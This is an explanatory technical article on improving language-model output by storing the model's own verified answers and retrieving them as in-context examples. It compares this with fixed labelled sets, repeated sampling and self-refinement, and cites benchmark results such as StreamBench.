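# Reusing a language model's own verified answers as in-context examples

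## What it means to reuse a model's own checked answers as examples

Reusing a language model's own verified answers can improve its output without further training. Software records the model's past queries and answers, discards the answers that failed a check, and includes a few of the remaining examples in the prompt when the model gets a similar query.

### Prompts, demonstrations and trajectories

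A language model continues a given text, called the *prompt*. In *zero-shot* prompting, the prompt contains no worked examples. A zero-shot translation prompt might hold only an instruction and the sentence to translate. *Few-shot* prompting first adds a few worked examples, such as sentences with their translations. Each example, a query together with its solution, is called a *demonstration*. Much of this vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

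This effect is called *in-context learning*. A model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, and the adaptation disappears when the examples are removed. "Learning" may not be the right word, since Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. The answer affects how much a wrong example hurts. An example with a mistake in it might still work if the model uses it only to identify the task, but if the model copies the example's method, it will copy the mistake too.

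Demonstrations can include working as well as answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out eight arithmetic problems with the intermediate steps, which they called a *chain of thought*. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he gets 6 new balls and has 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when the demonstration gave only the answer, but wrote its own steps and correctly answered 9 when the demonstration included them. On a benchmark of grade-school word problems, adding chains of thought to the demonstrations more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tested.

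Some tasks also require actions. An *agent* is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a database, a website or a simulated house. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has a model alternate between writing thoughts, taking actions and reading the observations that come back from the environment. The full record of one task is called a *trajectory*. In a household text game, a trajectory might start with a plan to find the pepper shaker, continue through several cabinets that don't contain it, and end at the one that does. All or part of a trajectory can serve as a demonstration for the next household task.

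Once the stored solutions no longer fit in the prompt, the system has to choose among them, which is called *retrieval*. It usually does this with *text embeddings*. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes a text embedding as a fixed-length list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning close together. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as vectors u and v. It is 1 when they point in the same direction. What counts as "similar" depends on how the embedding model was trained. Baidya notes that a model trained to match paraphrases won't necessarily put a question near its own correct answer, so comparing new questions with old questions is probably the safer default.

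### The loop

The store of past queries and solutions is the *pool*. Written as pseudocode, with M for the pool, the simplest version of the practice is short:

```
M = {}                          # the pool starts empty
for each incoming query x:
    E = retrieve(M, x)          # most similar past pairs, if any
    y = model(E, x)             # answer x with E in the prompt
    if verify(x, y) passes:
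        M = M + {(x, y)}        # keep the pair; otherwise M is unchanged
```

Sarukkai and Zhang describe the same procedure in words in *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*: attempt the task, check the attempt, store it if it succeeded, and retrieve it when a related task comes up. `verify` stands for whatever decides whether an answer passes. This *verifier* may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, the environment an agent acts in, a person clicking a thumbs-up button, agreement among several answers to the same query, or another model.

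The loop doesn't change the model's weights, but the model can answer the same query differently over time because the pool of examples grows. With a fixed labelled set, people supply or confirm the solutions in advance, and the collection doesn't change. In the loop, the demonstrations are the model's earlier answers, which were themselves produced from prompts containing still older answers. A good solution can therefore help produce more good ones, but bad solutions can also multiply this way if the verifier accepts them.

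### A database assistant

Suppose the analysts at a shop ask questions in English, and an assistant turns them into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One table lists customers and another lists orders. On the first morning the pool is empty. Someone asks how many customers in Norway placed an order in March. The prompt holds the question and the names of the tables and columns, with no examples, and the model writes:

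```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.country = 'NO'
  AND o.placed_on BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The query could have been wrong in at least two ways. The country column holds two-letter codes, so a search for "Norway" would have found nobody. Joining the tables yields one row per order, so without the word DISTINCT the query would have counted a customer who ordered twice as two customers. The query runs and returns 212, which the analyst finds matches the figure in the monthly report, so the question and its SQL go into the pool.

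A week later a colleague asks how many customers in Japan placed an order in April. The embedding of this question is close to that of the stored question about Norway, so the system puts the stored question and its SQL into the prompt, ahead of the new question. The model can copy the join, the country codes and the distinct count, but has to change the country and the dates. If it got the first answer partly by luck, it needs less luck this time, though it might have answered correctly without the example.

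Now suppose the model had left DISTINCT out of its first answer. If every Norwegian customer who ordered in March ordered exactly once, the faulty query also returns 212, which matches the monthly report. This is a *false pass*, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, even though the analyst compared the result with the true figure. The fault only shows in the Japanese count, where some customers ordered twice, and by then the model is copying the faulty query as its example.

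Past queries seem to help in this setting. In *MEM-SQL*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 1,600 database requests. Without any history, the models' SQL gave the right result 37.1% of the time on average. A fairly simple method that retrieves earlier questions and their SQL as demonstrations raised the average to about 44%, and their own system, which also stores reusable fragments of old queries, reached 50.0%. But the history in these tests was a fixed pool of 823 verified queries drawn from existing benchmarks, so the models were not reusing their own work. Wang and colleagues also derived every new request from that history, so a useful precedent always existed, which may not be true of a real analyst's next question.

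### Neighbouring practices

In *self-refinement*, a model revises its own answer to a query. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model criticise and rewrite its draft for up to four rounds, and carried nothing over to the next query.

Unchecked reuse puts the model's own outputs into the prompt without verifying them, so any errors in those outputs end up in the examples. *SELF-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with example questions and answers that the model generated.

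Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs changes its weights. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, trained it on the reasoning that ended in the known right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model.

These methods can overlap, since a system may refine and check a draft before storing it, and the stored answers can later become training data. Training on experience is still an active line of work. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains a small set of add-on weights on examples from an agent's acquired skills, once those skills have passed an admission step. *S3Gym* (2026) uses one protocol to compare placing past interactions in the prompt, condensing them into a summary, and training them into the weights. An operator can delete a bad entry from a pool to keep it out of future prompts (though answers copied from it may remain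 in the pool), but a bad training example continues to affect the weights until someone retrains the model.

A query that the model never answers correctly adds no correct entry to a pool of prompt examples and no training data for fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues found that their fine-tuning loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. They got round the limit by showing the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that led to it.

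### Where the practice came from

Around 2022, several groups had models produce part of a demonstration, either the example question or its answer, and took the rest from existing data. In 2023, Chen and colleagues used no real questions or labels. By then, agents were already saving some of their experience, usually in condensed form. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes three systems from that period: Reflexion wrote guidance for itself after failed attempts, ExpeL drew general insights from patterns across many trajectories, and Voyager built a library of skills as it explored.

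Wu, Tam and colleagues used the loop above in *StreamBench* (2024), letting a pool of outputs grow over a stream of queries and saving an output only if the feedback marked it correct. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian did the same with the complete successful trajectories of agents. *Adaptive Self-improvement LLM Agentic System for ML Library Development* (2025) describes a version for programming, in which agents write library code for a new AI chip and learn from their earlier solutions. The full system solved up to 96% of the tasks in its benchmark. Sarukkai and Zhang, who each worked on one of the two 2025 projects, later wrote that the projects had arrived at the same principles independently.

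By mid-2026, the plain version had become a baseline for newer methods. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), for example, compares against a version that stores each question with its worked solution and puts the most similar pair in the prompt.

### What "verified" can mean

A pass means that an answer satisfied one particular check, and checks vary widely in how much they establish. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, though someone may have formalised the wrong statement. Software tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to test. If a query runs without an error, one can conclude little more than that it is valid SQL for that database. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) gives an example in which three candidate queries for one question all run and return plausible values. One returns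 a person's display name and another the title of a post, and running them can't settle which query is right.

A correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Yao and colleagues sampled correct answers to questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Of the answers from chain-of-thought prompting, 14% rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% when the model could look things up as it went. These are small samples from 2022 models, and current rates may be quite different. A verifier that compares only final answers accepts correct answers with bad reasoning, so that reasoning enters the pool as part of the stored demonstration. Agent trajectories can likewise reach the goal despite decisions nobody would want repeated.

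It's also tempting to treat reliability as a property of the verifier alone. Call the share of pool entries that are correct the pool's *purity*. If the model answers correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then

purity = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. On easy queries, where the model is right 80% of the time, purity (the share of accepted answers that are correct) is about 94%. On hard queries, where the model is right 20% of the time, purity is 50%. The same verifier therefore gives lower purity on the queries where the model most needs good examples.

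Finally, a passed check only covers one query on the date it was checked. It is evidence that the SQL for Norway was right, but only indirect evidence that the SQL will help as an example for a question about Japan. If the shop later switches its country column from two-letter codes to full names, the stored query will still run but will return zero.

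## When to use self-made examples instead of a fixed labelled set

The usual alternative to a pool of a model's own answers is a fixed labelled set. For the shop's database assistant, an engineer might spend an afternoon writing sixteen questions with correct SQL, which would all go into every prompt. A self-made pool saves the engineer this work, but it starts empty, and people may never read most of its examples.

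### What each source costs and contains

| | Fixed labelled set | Self-made pool |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for a solution | A person who wrote or confirmed it | The verifier |
| Cost of one more example | Writing or confirming a solution | A check, plus the attempts that fail it |
| Growth | None | One entry per accepted answer |
| Match to incoming queries | Depends on what the writers foresaw | Entries come from the same stream |
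| Easy and hard queries | Writers can include hard ones on purpose | Mostly queries the model already solves |
| Errors | The writers' own mistakes | False passes, which later answers may copy |

A self-made pool still needs a signal of correctness, but nobody has to write the solutions, which is often the expensive part. Wu and colleagues point out that users can click a thumbs-up button far more easily than they can supply the exact code they wanted. If an attempt costs g, a check costs v and the model is right with probability p, each correct entry costs about (g + v)/p, because failed attempts cost money too. In a working assistant g is close to zero, since the analyst wanted an answer anyway. If a check takes one minute and writing the SQL takes ten, the pool is cheaper as long as the model is right more than a tenth of the time. But users may click without checking carefully, and to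 verify a query an analyst may have to work through the joins, which can take as long as writing it.

Keeping only accepted answers also skews the pool towards easy queries. Suppose 70% of the shop's questions are easy, and the model answers 90% of those correctly but only 20% of the hard ones. Even with a perfect verifier, hard questions then make up 9% of the pool (0.06 out of 0.69), compared with 30% of what the analysts ask. The engineer writing a labelled set can include as many hard questions as time allows.

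The pool at least contains questions that people really asked, which matters because even correct examples can reduce accuracy if they look unlike the queries. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled sentences as examples of sentiment classification, then replaced a growing share with edited sentences and updated their labels. For instance, they changed a positive sentence about a film that began "I can say" to a negative one that began "I can't say". Every example was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell across model families and sizes, in some cases below the score with no examples. Irrelevant numbers in the example questions could similarly reduce accuracy on maths word problems. An engineer who guesses wrongly what analysts will ask could create a labelled set with the same kind of mismatch.

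### The StreamBench comparison

*StreamBench* (Wu et al., 2024) directly compares the two sources of examples, using seven existing datasets turned into streams of 750 to 2,147 queries. The tasks are writing SQL (Spider, CoSQL and BIRD), writing Python code (DS-1000), calling software tools (ToolBench), choosing one of 49 diagnoses from a patient's profile (DDXPlus), and answering questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA). After each answer, the benchmark software used the dataset's reference solutions or tests to give the system one bit of feedback, correct or incorrect. This feedback is much less noisy than users' clicks would be.

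Wu and colleagues call the loop *Self-StreamICL*. They compared it with a baseline that used the same number of labelled demonstrations, 16 for most datasets and 4 for DS-1000 and HotpotQA. The baseline's solutions came from training data or from the researchers and were the same for every query.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers over the whole stream, including the early queries, when the pool of self-made examples was almost empty. The three-model figures are averages across GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

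| Dataset | Three models: no examples | Three models: labelled | Three models: self-made | GPT-4o: no examples | GPT-4o: labelled | GPT-4o: self-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 67.89 | 68.55 | 74.63 | 73.54 | 76.85 | 80.58 |
| CoSQL | 50.55 | 50.61 | 55.05 | 53.33 | 57.60 | 59.19 |
| BIRD | 29.60 | 30.40 | 35.31 | 34.42 | 36.25 | 42.63 |
| DS-1000 | 37.70 | 33.33 | 41.30 | 54.90 | 52.30 | 59.40 |
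| ToolBench | 61.38 | 68.58 | 71.33 | 72.40 | 71.47 | 76.27 |
| DDXPlus | 52.85 | 60.98 | 70.56 | 70.64 | 83.45 | 92.01 |
| HotpotQA | 48.49 | 53.11 | 54.80 | 65.53 | 66.87 | 67.00 |

Self-made examples beat labelled ones in every row, but the margin varied widely. On DDXPlus it was almost ten points in the three-model average. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o it was 0.13 points, which is two questions out of 1,500. Labelled examples did worse than none on DS-1000 and, with GPT-4o, on ToolBench. The two kinds of examples used similar numbers of prompt tokens (word pieces). With GPT-3.5 Turbo on DDXPlus, the total was 8.1 million with labelled examples, 7.8 million with self-made ones and 1.1 million with none. When Wu and colleagues reshuffled the streams five times, the ranking of the methods that learn from the stream mostly stayed the same.

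They also tested two older methods that keep both right and wrong answers and label each as right or wrong. *GrowPrompt* shows the model its latest answers, and *MemPrompt* retrieves answers from the whole history. On DDXPlus, MemPrompt averaged 54.02%, barely better than using no examples. With Gemini 1.0 Pro it scored 43.59%, compared with 50.57% for no examples.

Wu and colleagues reran both methods, once with only the wrong answers in the prompt and once with only the right ones. The wrong answers lowered performance, sometimes below the score with no examples, even though the prompt marked each one as incorrect. The right answers raised it, most consistently with MemPrompt. An explained mistake might be more useful than one only marked incorrect, since one bit of feedback can't show what was wrong with an answer.

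### More examples, or the model's own?

The results in the table can't show that models learn better from their own answers than from other people's, because the labelled examples were few and fixed, while the system picked self-made ones from a growing pool to resemble each query. The system stored every correct answer, so for DDXPlus the final pool held about 1,240 diagnoses on average (70.56% of 1,764), compared with 16 in the labelled set.

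On DDXPlus, it can hardly have mattered whether the answers came from the model or the dataset. The model replies with the number and name of a diagnosis from a list, so its correct answers are identical to the labels. Filling the pool with the dataset's labels for the same patients would have produced the same prompts. The ten-point advantage of self-made examples over the labelled set must therefore come from which patients appeared in the prompt.

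On the same benchmark, the three models reached 83.50% accuracy on DDXPlus when they took turns answering and shared one pool of verified answers. The best model using only its own answers reached 76.02%. The models were good at different diagnoses, so the shared pool probably covered more of them.

A correct SQL or Python program can take many forms, and a model might find its own form easier to reuse. Swapping ground-truth answers into the same retrieved examples can separate this effect from the effect of retrieval. An operator who already has thousands of labelled queries can retrieve from those and get much of the same benefit without building a self-made pool.

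### Reasoning in the model's own style

Who writes the demonstrations may matter more when they include reasoning, since there are many ways to justify the same answer. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) draw on a hypothesis from the psychology of memory that people recall something more easily in a context like the one in which they learned it (the *encoding specificity hypothesis*). If a model's training data contained a context C followed by a question x and its answer y, then a prompt made of C and x should make y a likely continuation. More loosely, demonstrations should work best when they read like the reasoning in the training data, as the model's own writing probably does.

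To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 labelled questions with their answers and had it explain each answer. They discarded explanations that didn't lead the model back to the given answer, and used five of the explained questions as demonstrations. Every method got the same questions and answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the reasoning, which StreamBench's does not. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was 55.6% with human-written reasoning and 57.5% with the model's own. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, the figures were 56.1% and 58.5% respectively. On a second medical set, the difference was 0.1 points. When the model wrote five different explanations per example and one was picked at random, the scores were between 56.6% and 59.7%.

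Zhao and colleagues then tested five models with their own and each other's explanations. Four of the five did best with their own. Llama 2 7B, the weakest, scored 30.6% with its own explanations, 28.4% with none, and 18.1% with those of GPT-3.5, a much stronger model. So using a stronger model's examples doesn't always help. But the style of the explanations may matter more than which model wrote them. After the researchers fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on GPT-3.5's explanations, Mistral's new explanations helped GPT-3.5 about four points more than GPT-3.5's own did.

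More recent work with many more examples mostly supports using a model's own solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models between 16 and 128 worked problems in number theory. With 128 problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 94.4% using its own solutions and 91.2% using those supplied with the dataset, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% and 86.9%. Chung and colleagues argue that the advantage shrinks as models get stronger, though the larger model gained more in this test. The smaller model did better with the larger model's solutions when given 16 or 32 examples, but better with its own when given 64 or 128.

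The self-written examples didn't have to be correct. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain randomly chosen wrong answers, and MedQA accuracy was 59.4% with those explanations as examples, compared with 59.6% with explanations of correct answers. Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% in geometry with sixteen of its own wrong solutions as examples, and 23.6% with sixteen correct solutions from the dataset.

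This is hard to reconcile with StreamBench, where wrong answers did harm. The content of the examples may explain the difference. A model can learn only the error from a wrong diagnosis with no working, whereas a worked solution can contain several good steps before a wrong last line, and can also show the model what format and level of detail to use. The working does seem to matter once there is enough of it. When Chung and colleagues kept the questions and answers but gave every example the same working, the 14-billion-parameter model's score did not fall with 16 geometry examples, but fell from 73.1% to 70.6% with 128.

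A strict verifier is still important. The experiments where wrong examples did little harm didn't feed new answers back into the pool, so one mistake couldn't lead to others. StreamBench is closer to how a pool works in practice, and wrong answers reduced performance in its experiments.

### Filling a labelled set with model-written reasoning

A labelled set often has answers but not the reasoning behind them. Reinforced in-context learning (Agarwal et al., 2024) samples several chains of thought from the model for each labelled question and keeps those that reach the labelled answer. STaR uses the same filter to choose training data. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) uses a variant in which the model sees the answer and explains it, so one sample per question can be enough.

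This combines the two sources, since people verify the answers and the model writes the reasoning. The sampling version still yields no examples for questions the model never gets right. The version that shows the model the answer can include those questions, but the model may write a justification that would not have led it to the answer.

Honda and colleagues used examples of this kind to compare ways of presenting a labelled set to GPT-4.1. Across eight reasoning tasks, eight fixed examples gave 87.1% accuracy. Retrieving eight by embedding similarity gave 89.1%, and using 100 or 150 fixed examples gave 91.0%, at about eighteen times the prompt length. All the examples came from the same source, so who wrote them doesn't explain the gains of two and four points. Some of StreamBench's gain presumably also comes from how the examples are chosen or how many are used.

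However, these tasks were favourable, because Honda and colleagues kept only the eight from a larger collection on which many examples beat a few by more than one point. The maths and science benchmarks MATH500, GSM8K and GPQA did not meet this threshold.

### Whether reasoning models still gain from examples

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that answer immediately or after a short chain of thought. *Reasoning models* are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt contains examples, and demonstrations can seriously harm their performance. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) prompted five smaller reasoning models with worked problems that included full reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, choosing the problems most similar to each test question.

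On the AIME 2025 maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. Two of the five models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the style should have suited them, but a matching style evidently isn't enough to prevent the loss.

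Some of the failures came from treating the new problem like the old one. In one case, the example and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The model reused the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22 and had different requirements. In other cases, the model failed to adopt a method that would have worked. One example listed every forbidden pair of neighbours. The new problem involved choosing from sixteen chairs and did not allow three chosen chairs in a row, so the model should have listed the forbidden triples, but it banned pairs instead.

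Wang and colleagues turned the loss into a gain by having the model compare the example problem with the new one, write down which techniques carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's reasoning. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% on AIME, up from 42.0% with no examples. Much of that gain may come from the extra computation, since a majority vote over three ordinary attempts with no examples reached 46.7%.

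Tests from 2026 look better for demonstrations, but several compare more examples with fewer rather than with none. Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models improved on maths as the number of examples rose from 16 to 128. On geometry, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% to 73.1% while writing 24% less reasoning per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76% on the same geometry problems but rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on questions about detective novels. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a benchmark of character-level tasks such as finding the longest string in a list, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 81.9% with one example to 88.6% with four when it reasoned before answering. It scored higher without reasoning, at 89.9% with one example and 95.2% with four.

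The results of Wang and colleagues and those of Chung and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look. Wang and colleagues used up to three long examples, chosen for their similarity to the question. The gains with many examples came from sets not matched to the question, and when Chung and colleagues did choose the most similar problems, maths accuracy got worse. Copying from examples that closely resemble the question would explain both findings.

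Examples may still be useful where the right answer differs from what a model would give by default. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) makes that case for models that answer questions about images. The shop's conventions present a similar problem in text, because a model can't work out by reasoning alone that this database stores Norway as "NO".

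Correct examples can also hurt ordinary models, not just reasoning models. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five ordinary models sort 200 news articles into four topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini went from 0.84 with no examples to 0.90 with eight. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.88 with none and did worse with every number of examples they tried. The sample is small, and the examples were always grouped by topic, which could account for some of the loss.

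A written instruction can also make examples unnecessary. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure how many examples a description of the task replaces. In their test problem, each output is y = w·x plus noise, where w is a hidden list of d numbers. The description gives an estimate of w with precision c, which is one divided by the variance of the error in each number. Predicting from the description alone gives an expected squared error of d/c. An ideal predictor that starts out knowing almost nothing has an error of d/(t − d − 1) after t examples. The two are equal when

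t = c + d + 1.

With d = 5 and c = 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes a different task, it is worth only about 4.7 examples when the prompt contains none, and making it more precise hardly helps. Examples can show whether the description applies, so after 100 of them, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5 examples.

When Nguyen and colleagues put such descriptions into prompts for real language models, most models came close to the ideal predictor only with reasoning on. Without it, they made far too little use of a precise description. So telling a reasoning model in one line that countries have two-letter codes and that customer counts need DISTINCT might help as much as a pool of examples. There is more reason to use examples when nobody has written the rule down or when the instructions may be out of date.

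### Choosing a source, or mixing them

It makes sense to start by checking whether examples help at all. Honda and colleagues recommend trying a new task on a small subset of the data first, because there is no precise way to predict which tasks benefit from many examples. The trial should include a prompt with clear instructions and no examples, particularly for a reasoning model.

If examples help, a fixed labelled set is the better choice when the queries fall into a few stable types that someone can label examples for in an afternoon. It's also safer when the only available check is weak, or when a wrong answer that looks right would have serious consequences. A fixed set is also better if the model fails most of the queries, because there won't be many correct answers to collect.

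A self-made pool is more attractive when varied, unpredictable queries keep coming and a reliable way to check answers already exists, such as software tests that a team runs anyway. The model should also be right often enough to fill the pool, including on the kinds of query where it needs help. If it only succeeds on easy questions, the pool will grow quickly but won't be much use.

Most systems can use both. A few labelled examples can start the pool, so that the first users don't get answers from a prompt with no examples, and accepted answers can be added later. Sarukkai and colleagues began this way, and their agents went on to outperform agents using only the small human-written set in the household game ALFWorld. At the shop, the engineer could write five or six examples on the first day, covering the country codes and the need to count customers only once. It would be better to save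 the rest of the afternoon's work for a month later and write solutions to the questions the assistant keeps getting wrong, since the assistant can't supply those itself. Each entry should include its source, so that the engineer can fall back on the human-written examples if the pool turns out to contain a bad answer.

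## Producing answers to keep by repeated sampling and self-refinement

A pool can only hold answers the model has managed to produce. When the first attempt at a query fails, a system can sample more answers from the same prompt, or it can show the model the failed answer and ask for a better one. Both methods get more queries into the pool but require more computation.

### Sampling several answers

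A language model usually chooses each piece of its output at random, weighted by probability, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Suppose the model answers a certain query correctly with probability p. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one correct answer is

yield = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.2, four independent samples have a 59% chance of including at least one correct answer (1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59). If p = 0.02, the chance is 8%, and it takes about 35 samples to reach 50%.

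A system that stops at the first correct answer or after k attempts makes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts per query on average, which is just under three in the first example. Dividing by the yield gives 1/p, so each correct answer in that example takes five attempts on average, whatever the limit. Raising the limit doesn't change this average for queries with the same p, but it does shift a larger share of the attempts to hard queries, where 1/p is large.

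*Coverage* is the share of queries with at least one correct sample. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one sample and 56% with 250.

That is a large gain, but far less than the formula predicts from the average success rate. If every issue had p = 0.159, sixteen samples would have solved 94% of them. In practice, p varies between queries, and extra samples don't help with queries the model can't solve. If half the queries have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.2, but four samples per query solve 44% of the queries rather than 59%. An operator who wants to predict the yield should therefore sample several answers to each of a few dozen queries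 and look at how the successes are distributed across them.

Coverage only helps if something can pick out the correct sample, as software can in programming and formal proof. With a weaker verifier, each retry is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Independent samples ignore whatever the earlier attempts got right. Two methods from 2023 tried to use it.

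In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues use one model with three prompts. The first is for a draft, the second is for feedback that identifies a specific fault and proposes a remedy, and the third is for a rewrite. The third prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until its feedback indicates that the work is done or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. In one example, the draft program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the rewrite uses.

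With GPT-4, self-refinement raised the share of programs successfully optimised from 27.3% to 36.0%. The score for writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. The maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the model rarely identified its own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain on maths grew to more than five points.

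*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), retries the whole task using notes from earlier attempts. An *actor* attempts the task and an *evaluator* judges the attempt. If it fails, the model responds to a third prompt by writing a note that explains the failure and plans a better attempt. The next attempt starts afresh, with only the last one to three notes included to limit the prompt's length.

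In a household text game, for example, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, which also had a lamp, but walked to desk 2 and tried and failed to turn on a lamp there. The note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp. The agent solved 130 of 134 such tasks within twelve rounds of attempts. The evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a note when the agent kept repeating an action or had taken more than 30 actions.

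For programming, the model wrote its own tests and retried when a program failed them. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 improved only with both tests and notes, scoring 68% compared with 60% for a single attempt. It stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with notes alone, because without tests it kept editing programs that already worked. Poor tests also lowered accuracy. On a second Python benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion did slightly worse than a single attempt.

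### Revision without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the early gains from self-refinement owed much to outside information. Several experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. On grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% before revision, 84.3% after revision with this help, and 74.7% after two rounds without it. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round without the correct answers cut accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, because asking the model to find problems led it to switch to other plausible options.

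Some of Self-Refine's gains also came from a weak initial prompt. When the task was to fit concepts into a sentence, the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the initial prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and refining it lowered the score to 75.1%. An operator should probably improve the initial prompt before adding revisions.

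A system that fills a pool has an advantage here because it has to check answers anyway. It can stop as soon as one passes, as the experiments with correct answers did. At the shop, suppose the assistant's SQL counts 240 customers but the monthly report has 212. The analyst can tell the model about the mismatch, and the model may then notice that it counted some customers twice. Huang and colleagues refute the claim that a model can reliably correct its own mistakes without such a signal.

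Later models do better on their own, but mainly on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks. One was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision raised Mistral Large's score on SAT from 35% to 65%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but made 13.25% wrong. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only one or two points on BBEH, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning.

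Models can also catch errors partway through an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested sometimes recovered from mistakes that researchers had inserted into its reasoning, though all except DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, but this may be because harder questions prompted longer corrections.

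### Revise, or start again?

With a reliable verifier, revising a failed answer adds more verified answers to the pool per attempt than drawing a fresh sample only when the revision is more likely to succeed. The failed answer can raise or lower the revision's chance of success, because it may contain useful steps or lead the model to repeat the same mistake.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the second effect often outweighs the first. They compared independent samples with chains of revisions on competition maths and programming, with the same number of solutions for each. Independent samples did better overall, perhaps partly because the researchers took a majority vote over them but used only the last answer in a chain. But the gap remained, and sometimes grew, when they assumed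 a perfect verifier that chose the best solution from either set. A system filling a pool is in a similar position.

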